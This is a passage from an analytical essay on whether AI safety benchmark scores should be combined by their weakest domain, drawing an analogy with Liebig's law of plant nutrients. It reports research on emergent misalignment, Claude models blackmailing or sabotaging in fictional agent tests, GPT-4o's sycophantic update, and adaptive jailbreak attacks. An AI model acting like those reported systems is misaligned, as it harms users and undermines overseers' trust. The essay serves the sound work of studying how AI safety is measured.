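Copyright correlated less strongly with the other six domains (0.34 to 0.64) than those six did with one another (mostly about 0.65 to 0.85). Stewart and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse.

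Without the copyright prompts, separating direct requests from those with background text still improved the predictions, but only from about 75% to 76%. For requests about weapons, hacking, harassment and the like, one trait is a good approximation, although Stewart and colleagues are right that it isn't exact.

### Safety scores for agents

In tests of agents, a small sample can easily suggest a relationship between domains. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several agent benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify which records of agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists attackers' hidden instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out users' harmful requests.

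Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records in R-Judge. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like another form of the trade-off with over-refusal, since models that declined harmful tasks also seemed to see danger in harmless records.

Chance alone could explain the first result. When two rankings of $n$ models are unrelated, their correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. The first result, −0.64, is only about one and a half standard deviations from zero. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5. The estimate of +0.02 is not very precise either. Leaving out one company's models could move it as low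 as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

The benchmarks ranked the same models differently. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, at 0.89, but the second-worst InjecAgent score, and it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well by failing at the tasks.

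One relationship held up after adjusting for general knowledge. AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks in ordinary chat. The plausible range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result makes sense because both tests measure willingness to help with something harmful.

### Which behaviours move together

These studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Zhang and colleagues found one main factor when they tested refusal across many topics, while the researchers who found several factors had mostly compared different behaviours. The table lists the main correlations and, using the formula given earlier, the share of model pairs that two measures with each correlation would rank in opposite orders. The correlations are only roughly comparable, because some are between estimated traits and others between plain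 rankings.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Pairs in opposite orders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks of refusal | 0.89 | 15% | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
| Harm domains in HarmBench, without copyright | about 0.65 to 0.85 | 18% to 27% | Stewart and colleagues |
| Harmful tasks for agents and jailbreaks in chat | 0.72 | 24% | Wang and colleagues |
| Copyright and other harm domains | 0.34 to 0.64 | 28% to 39% | Stewart and colleagues |
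| Harmful tasks for agents and recognising harmless records | 0.02 | 49% | Wang and colleagues |
| Refusal and truthfulness | 0.01 | 50% | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
| Refusal and avoiding over-refusal | −0.67 to −0.77 | 73% to 78% | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |

The domains of a typical chatbot benchmark, such as hate, weapons and self-harm, are mostly topics on which a model can refuse requests, so they belong near the top of the table. For these domains, the mean and the minimum will usually rank models similarly. Truthfulness, over-refusal and the detection of unsafe actions are different behaviours, and adding any of them makes the choice between the mean and the minimum matter much more.

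This explanation is plausible but not established, because some findings do not fit it. Desai and colleagues found weak agreement even among benchmarks of refusal, and Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusal, grouped with TruthfulQA. Differences in scoring may account for both findings, but nobody has yet tested this by giving the same models the same prompts under several scoring methods.

### Changing one thing and measuring the rest

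A developer cannot use correlations between models to predict how repairing one safety domain in a model will affect its others. Good farmland may be rich in both nitrogen and phosphorus, but spreading nitrogen on a poor field does not add phosphorus. The closest equivalent to a fertiliser trial is an experiment that changes a model or its training and then measures behaviour that the change did not target.

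The crudest such experiment deletes the internal direction that controls refusal. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared intact models with these altered versions on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. When reasonably capable AI models ran and judged the test, an intact model outscored its altered version in at least 89% of comparisons between single runs. That fits a shared refusal mechanism. But when they compared two ordinary models, Borealis and Gemma 3, for use by a Norwegian public body, which one was safer depended on the category of scenario and the measure of risk. Even with a shared mechanism, models can evidently have different weak points.

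Training on a narrow task can also damage a model's behavior in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The misaligned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a refusal test alone would have missed much of the harm.

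Training data meant to repair one weak domain can therefore change other behaviours that nobody thought to connect with it. This spread can also help the developer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to reverse the damage.

Anthropic's experiments more closely resemble an ordinary repair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing people for crimes in fictional tests where the model acts as an agent. They attribute the problem mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without tools. Good behaviour in chat did not carry over reliably to agent tasks.

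They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on average across the three kinds of test.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
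| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas and used less than a twentieth of the text, even though they involved no tools and the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. Training on what looks like a different domain had repaired the weak one, which in Sprengel's terms is like adding nitrogen to soil and finding more phosphorus in it.

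If these tests were the model's weakest domain, the two methods would get the same credit under a minimum rule. But the model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training directly on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on measures it had not targeted. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training risky because it removes the visible symptom and makes the wider problem harder to detect. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the lowest domain score as a target, since the quickest way to raise that score may be the one that improves safety least.

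Another indirect method, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary chat training improved the results somewhat. These findings come from one company's models on a few fictional scenarios, and they do not include scores for domains such as privacy or hate. They support the idea that safety training can spread, but do not show that it spreads to every domain.

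Anthropic's later assessment was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which the most obvious method also had the narrowest effects. If narrow effects are the usual result, work on a strong domain will seldom improve a weak one, and developers will have to work on the weak domain directly. They will also need tests they did not train on to tell whether the model's behaviour has improved or only its score.

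Targeted repairs can work when the failure is easy to measure. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents doing alignment research had reduced ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The company did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If they don't, a newly repaired domain could become the weakest again after the next round of training.

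## Where the comparison with plant nutrients fails

Liebig's law relies on facts about farming that are obvious enough to go unstated. A farmer can weigh the harvest, nitrogen has a chemical definition, and nothing in the soil searches for a plant's weak point. People who score AI safety have no comparable measure of the outcome and no chemistry to define their domains, so a defender of the minimum rule has to choose both, which Liebig never had to do. But some people do search AI models for weak points, so the minimum rule fits misuse better than it fits crops.

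### Safety has no harvest

Researchers can test Liebig's law by adding phosphorus to one plot, leaving another alone and weighing both harvests. Many studies instead measure how much of each nutrient the plants took up, but Rietra, Heinen and colleagues (2017) used yield in *Effects of Nutrient Antagonism and Synergism on Yield and Fertilizer Use Efficiency* because they wanted to improve fertilisation. Researchers can measure either uptake or yield without first assuming how nutrients combine.

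Overall safety has no agreed measure, and Yu and colleagues deny that it is a single concept. It could be measured by expected harm, the total damage a model does to everyone who uses it. If harms in different domains add up, a weighted average is then correct by definition, and Liebig's law is wrong regardless of the data. Overall safety could also be measured by attacker success, the most harm that someone can do by choosing the domain, which makes a severity-weighted minimum correct by definition. A test based on either measure would mostly confirm the assumption behind it.

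Recorded incidents, such as lawsuits and injuries, are closer to a harvest because people record them without using an aggregation rule. But few harms leave a record, and the share that does varies between domains. For copyright in general, Yu and colleagues cite about 4,000 new federal lawsuits a year in the United States and about two million takedown notices, or roughly one lawsuit per 500 notices. Someone who hurts themselves after bad advice from a chatbot may leave no record that mentions it. Because copyright owners have lawyers, a researcher who counted lawsuits could wrongly conclude that copyright is the limiting factor in AI safety.

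The choice of outcome can also change how well each rule performs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) presents a scheme for grading audits of AI agents on three axes. The paper uses rank correlation to test how well several rules order all 64 possible combinations of grades by the faults an audit would detect.

| Rule | Average detection across types of fault | Detection of the worst-covered type |
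|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Product | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The minimum clearly beats the mean on the average but barely beats it on the worst case, although one might expect the mean to do best on the average and the minimum on the worst case. The product is slightly ahead on both. This is probably because a weak grade on one axis limits what the others can achieve. Most safety domains are not related in this way, so the figures are not evidence for using a minimum across hate, privacy and weapons. The paper does find that the mean overstates an audit's quality, which the minimum rarely does.

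A defender of the minimum rule can partly solve this problem by choosing a narrow outcome in advance. For example, independent attackers could get a week both before and after developers repair a single domain to do as much harm as possible in a controlled test. If only repairs to the weakest domain reduced the damage, that would be good evidence for the rule as a guide to misuse, though it would not show that the rule is right for safety in general.

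### Low compared with what

Plants need nutrients in very different amounts, so Liebig's law compares the amount of each nutrient with what the plant requires. According to the review *Stable Isotope Fractionation of Metals and Metalloids in Plants*, plants have sufficient potassium at 10,000 to 60,000 micrograms per gram of dry matter, and sufficient boron at 5 to 60. A plant with 8,000 micrograms of potassium and 20 of boron per gram is short of potassium, although it contains 400 times as much potassium as boron.

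A model's weakest domain depends on what testers compare its violation rates with, even though the rates seem to share a common scale because they are all percentages. Here are a hypothetical model's rates next to the reference rates from MLCommons' trial benchmark.

| Domain | Model's violation rate | Reference's rate | Model's rate divided by reference's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-related crimes | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1 |
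| Weapons | 1.2% | 0.3% | 4 |

The model's weakest domain is sex-related crimes when measured by the raw rate, but weapons when measured against the reference rate. Unlike a plant's nutrient requirement, which is a property of the plant, the reference rate only reflects how other models perform.

A third scale weights violations by severity. On that scale, weapons is the weaker domain if a typical weapons violation does more than 2.5 times as much harm as one about sex-related crimes. That seems likely, but testers usually grade severity in levels, which rank harms without showing how far apart they are. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, rates each type of problem in a reply from 0 to 5, where suggesting an over-the-counter saline rinse is a 1 and telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5. The study uses the highest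 rating as the overall risk instead of adding the ratings, because nothing shows that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2.

Suppose one reply has three problems rated 3 and another has one problem rated 5. Which reply has the higher total depends on the numbers that testers assign to the levels.

| Reply | Sum with levels worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Sum with levels worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
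| Three problems at level 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| One problem at level 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 |

The sum reverses the order of the two replies, but the highest level gives the same order whatever the levels are worth. This is a real advantage for a worst-domain rule, which needs only an order of severity. (The rule ignores how many problems there are, so the medical study reports that number separately.)

Unfortunately, the advantage disappears when testers also have to consider how often violations happen. Nobody can say whether 3% of replies at level 3 is worse than 1.2% at level 5 without deciding how much worse level 5 is. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific requests, makes that decision by multiplying:

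$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

Here $H$ is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. $E$ measures how usable the answer is and $N$ measures how much danger it adds, each from 1 to 4. For equally harmful answers, a level 5 question therefore counts five times as much as a level 1 question.

That cap can change which domain is weakest. The four-domain model from earlier sections had violation rates of 2% on weapons and 18% on self-harm. Multiplied by the invented harms of 50 and 5 per violation, those rates made weapons worse, with a score of 1.00 against 0.90 for self-harm. If testers put weapons at level 5 and self-harm at level 3 and multiplied the rates by those levels instead, self-harm would be worse, with 0.54 against 0.10 for weapons.

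The limits described earlier, set separately for each domain, are the best fix and the closest equivalent to a plant's nutrient requirements. An agronomist can find out what a plant requires by growing it, but someone has to decide how much help with nerve gas is acceptable.

### Domains that a committee can split

Unlike a nutrient such as nitrogen, a safety domain can be split in two in a way that makes a model look worse. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* carefully documents how a few members of MLCommons' working group did most of the work on the trial version's 13 categories over ten weeks, with advice from weekly meetings and interviews with 12 outside experts. The categories are sensible, but other sensible people could have divided them differently. For instance, help with making a chemical weapon counts under weapons, while encouragement to use one counts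 under violent crime.

Moving a domain boundary can change a minimum score even if the model stays the same. If the committee splits a domain with 1,000 prompts and 20 violations into halves, and one half contains more of the violations, that half will score lower than the whole domain did.

| | Prompts | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original domain | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| One half | 500 | 18 | 3.6% |
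| Other half | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

If this was the model's weakest domain, its worst rate rises from 2% to 3.6%. The pooled average stays the same because the prompts and replies haven't changed, but the simple mean across domains can change because the old domain now counts twice. A random split of the prompts would also raise the worst rate, to about 2.35% on average, because one half usually gets more than ten of the violations.

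Merging domains can never raise the worst violation rate, and it often lowers it, so a committee could improve every model's minimum score by merging categories. MLCommons did merge elections into specialised advice for version 1.0, though by then it no longer used the minimum for its overall grade. Splitting a domain can never lower the worst rate. If a committee kept dividing until each domain held one prompt, any model with a single violation would have a worst rate of 100%.

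Finer domains can also reveal important problems. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026, Anthropic reported that an automatic classifier had found sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. A benchmark with one domain for personal guidance would show 9%, while one with a domain for each topic would show 38% as its worst result. Claude's behavior would be the same under both benchmarks, although the second would be more useful to someone trying to reduce sycophancy.

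Safety categories can also overlap, whereas nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus are separate elements. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a reply endorsing violent crime against a particular race belongs under both hate and violent crime.

The contrast with chemistry is only partial, because plant scientists also need criteria for calling an element a nutrient. *On the Role of Iodine in Plants* traces the standard criteria to Arnon and Stout. In a recent version, a plant must be unable to complete its life cycle without the element, no other element can replace it, and it must take part directly in the plant's metabolism. People chose these criteria, but experiments can show whether an element meets them. The MLCommons criteria leave much more to judgment, because they covered hazards that were widely recognised as illegal or that posed heightened risks to society or individuals.

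A defender of the minimum rule can limit the problem by fixing the domains before testing any models and splitting one later only if its parts clearly behave differently. Another option is the worst-case score that Emmerson and colleagues use. It takes the minimum within each test item, so moving a boundary between domains does not change any item's result. But a strong domain can still make up for a weak one under that score, so it is more a replacement for the minimum rule than a fix.

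### The weakest domain may be missing from the test

Plant scientists now count 17 essential elements, compared with the 12 in Sprengel's example. Nickel was the last to be added. *Hidden Nickel Deficiency?* dates the first evidence to 1983, when soybeans grown without nickel built up toxic amounts of urea in their leaves. In 1987, barley grown without nickel for three generations failed to produce viable grain. So people used the law of the minimum with an incomplete list for about 160 years.

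A missing nutrient shows up in the crop. A farmer who has never heard of nickel can still see that the barley has failed, even if every known nutrient is plentiful. But if a safety benchmark doesn't test a domain, failures in that domain have no effect on the score.

MLCommons' trial benchmark tested seven of its 13 categories, leaving out privacy, defamation, elections, specialised advice, intellectual property and sexual content. If each category were equally likely to be a model's weakest, the weakest would be untested 46% of the time, and the lowest tested grade would not be the true minimum. MLCommons warned that the benchmark could reveal a lack of safety but could not show that a system was safe.

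A gap can also exist within a domain that testers cover. AILuminate's judges check medical advice for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so a model could get a perfect score for specialised advice while telling patients to take the wrong dose.

An untested domain usually distorts an average less than it distorts a minimum. Suppose a model scores 0.98 in each of 12 tested domains and would score 0.50 in a thirteenth. Including the thirteenth would lower the mean from 0.98 to 0.94 and the minimum from 0.98 to 0.50. A reported minimum is supposed to mean that no domain scores lower, and one omission can make that badly wrong.

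This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. The model encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its other tests generally looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. Public use revealed the missing test, as a failed barley crop reveals a missing nutrient, but by then people had already received the bad advice.

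The simplest fix is to describe the score as the lowest among the tested domains and to leave the overall grade blank if an important domain has no test. Testers can also look for domains that nobody has listed, but they rarely do. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks tested only known types of failure with fixed methods, and only two explored entirely unforeseen ones. Searching cannot prove that a list is complete, so the minimum rule can never guarantee that the score comes from the weakest domain.

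### Improvements that do damage elsewhere

Under the law of the minimum, extra nitrogen on a field short of another nutrient is wasted but harmless. Repairs to AI models often do harm. For example, a repair that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. The law fails for crops in the same way, because too much of a nutrient can damage them. *Cobalt*, a review of that element's role in plants, repeats the old principle that every element is toxic at a high enough concentration.

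A nutrient can also do harm simply because another is missing, as in some of the experiments that Harpole and colleagues collected. Rietra and colleagues give an example from wheat on soil short of copper.

| Yield in grams per plant | No added nitrogen | Added nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| No added copper | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| Added copper | 1.50 | 1.96 |

Liebig's law correctly identifies copper as the nutrient to add first, but it wrongly predicts that adding nitrogen alone will have no effect. Nitrogen alone cut the yield by 17%. Once the plants had copper, the same nitrogen raised their yield by 31%.

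Rietra and colleagues reviewed 94 articles and classified how pairs of nutrients interacted. They compared the yield with both nutrients to the yield expected from multiplying their separate effects, much as in Mitscherlich and Baule's formula. The combined yield was higher than expected in 43 cases, about equal in 35 and lower in 17. They call the last group antagonistic, although two antagonistic nutrients can still raise the yield together. Most of the antagonism was between metals such as copper, iron, manganese and zinc.

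Interactions between safety domains are similarly uneven. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models on nine kinds of test, finds that stricter safety goes with lower usefulness, while privacy is largely independent of the other qualities. The side effects of a repair also depend on the method. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tests steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. Of two methods aimed at the same type of false statement in Llama 3.1 8B, one reduced another type and the other made it worse. All the most efficient methods for changing refusal also affected the models' social behaviour.

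Changes that seem harmless individually can cause harm when combined. In its early explanation of the sycophantic update, OpenAI said it had combined changes that each looked beneficial, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy under control.

The minimum rule can help limit some of this damage if testers measure every domain again after each repair. Suppose a model scores 0.82 on self-harm and 0.90 on answering harmless requests, and every point gained on self-harm lowers the score on harmless requests by half a point. The minimum rises until both scores reach about 0.87 and then falls, so developers can see when to stop. If they relied on the mean instead, they would have reason to continue, because it would keep rising.

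But the minimum rule misses damage to any domain that stays above the lowest score. If privacy fell from 0.99 to 0.88 during the same repair, the drop would not affect the overall score. Developers therefore need to look at all the domain scores, whichever rule they use. They can also try to avoid the damage by adjusting the model only under certain conditions, which often worked about as well in the steering experiments and had fewer side effects.

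### Soil does not look for the weak point

A crop short of phosphorus grows badly because growth requires every nutrient. The minimum also matters for safety scores, but for the opposite reason, since an attacker needs only one safeguard to fail.

This difference favours the minimum rule. In crops, co-limitation makes the minimum less accurate as nutrient shortages become more equal. For the attacker described earlier, who will do any kind of harm, the severity-weighted minimum is exact even if the other domains are nearly as bad as the worst one.

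Attackers also change the violation rates, and soil has no equivalent of an attacker. Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert who adapts to a particular model to get far more unsafe replies than AILuminate's fixed prompts do. They describe an early study by the company PRISM Eval in which the effectiveness of automated attacks rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on others, and the effectiveness of some varied with the type of harmful behaviour requested. A domain that looks strong against ordinary prompts could therefore be the weakest under attack. To apply the minimum rule to misuse, testers need violation rates from people or programs that are trying hard to get unsafe replies in each domain.

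Anyone who scores a model by its weakest domain also assumes that attackers can find that domain. Someone who picks three of 12 domains at random has only a one in four chance of including it, so the damage an amateur does will probably fall between the average and the worst case. Published domain grades make the search easier, though they help an attacker far less than the models' replies would. MLCommons kept those replies private in its trial, partly because unsafe ones could help skilled users get past safeguards.
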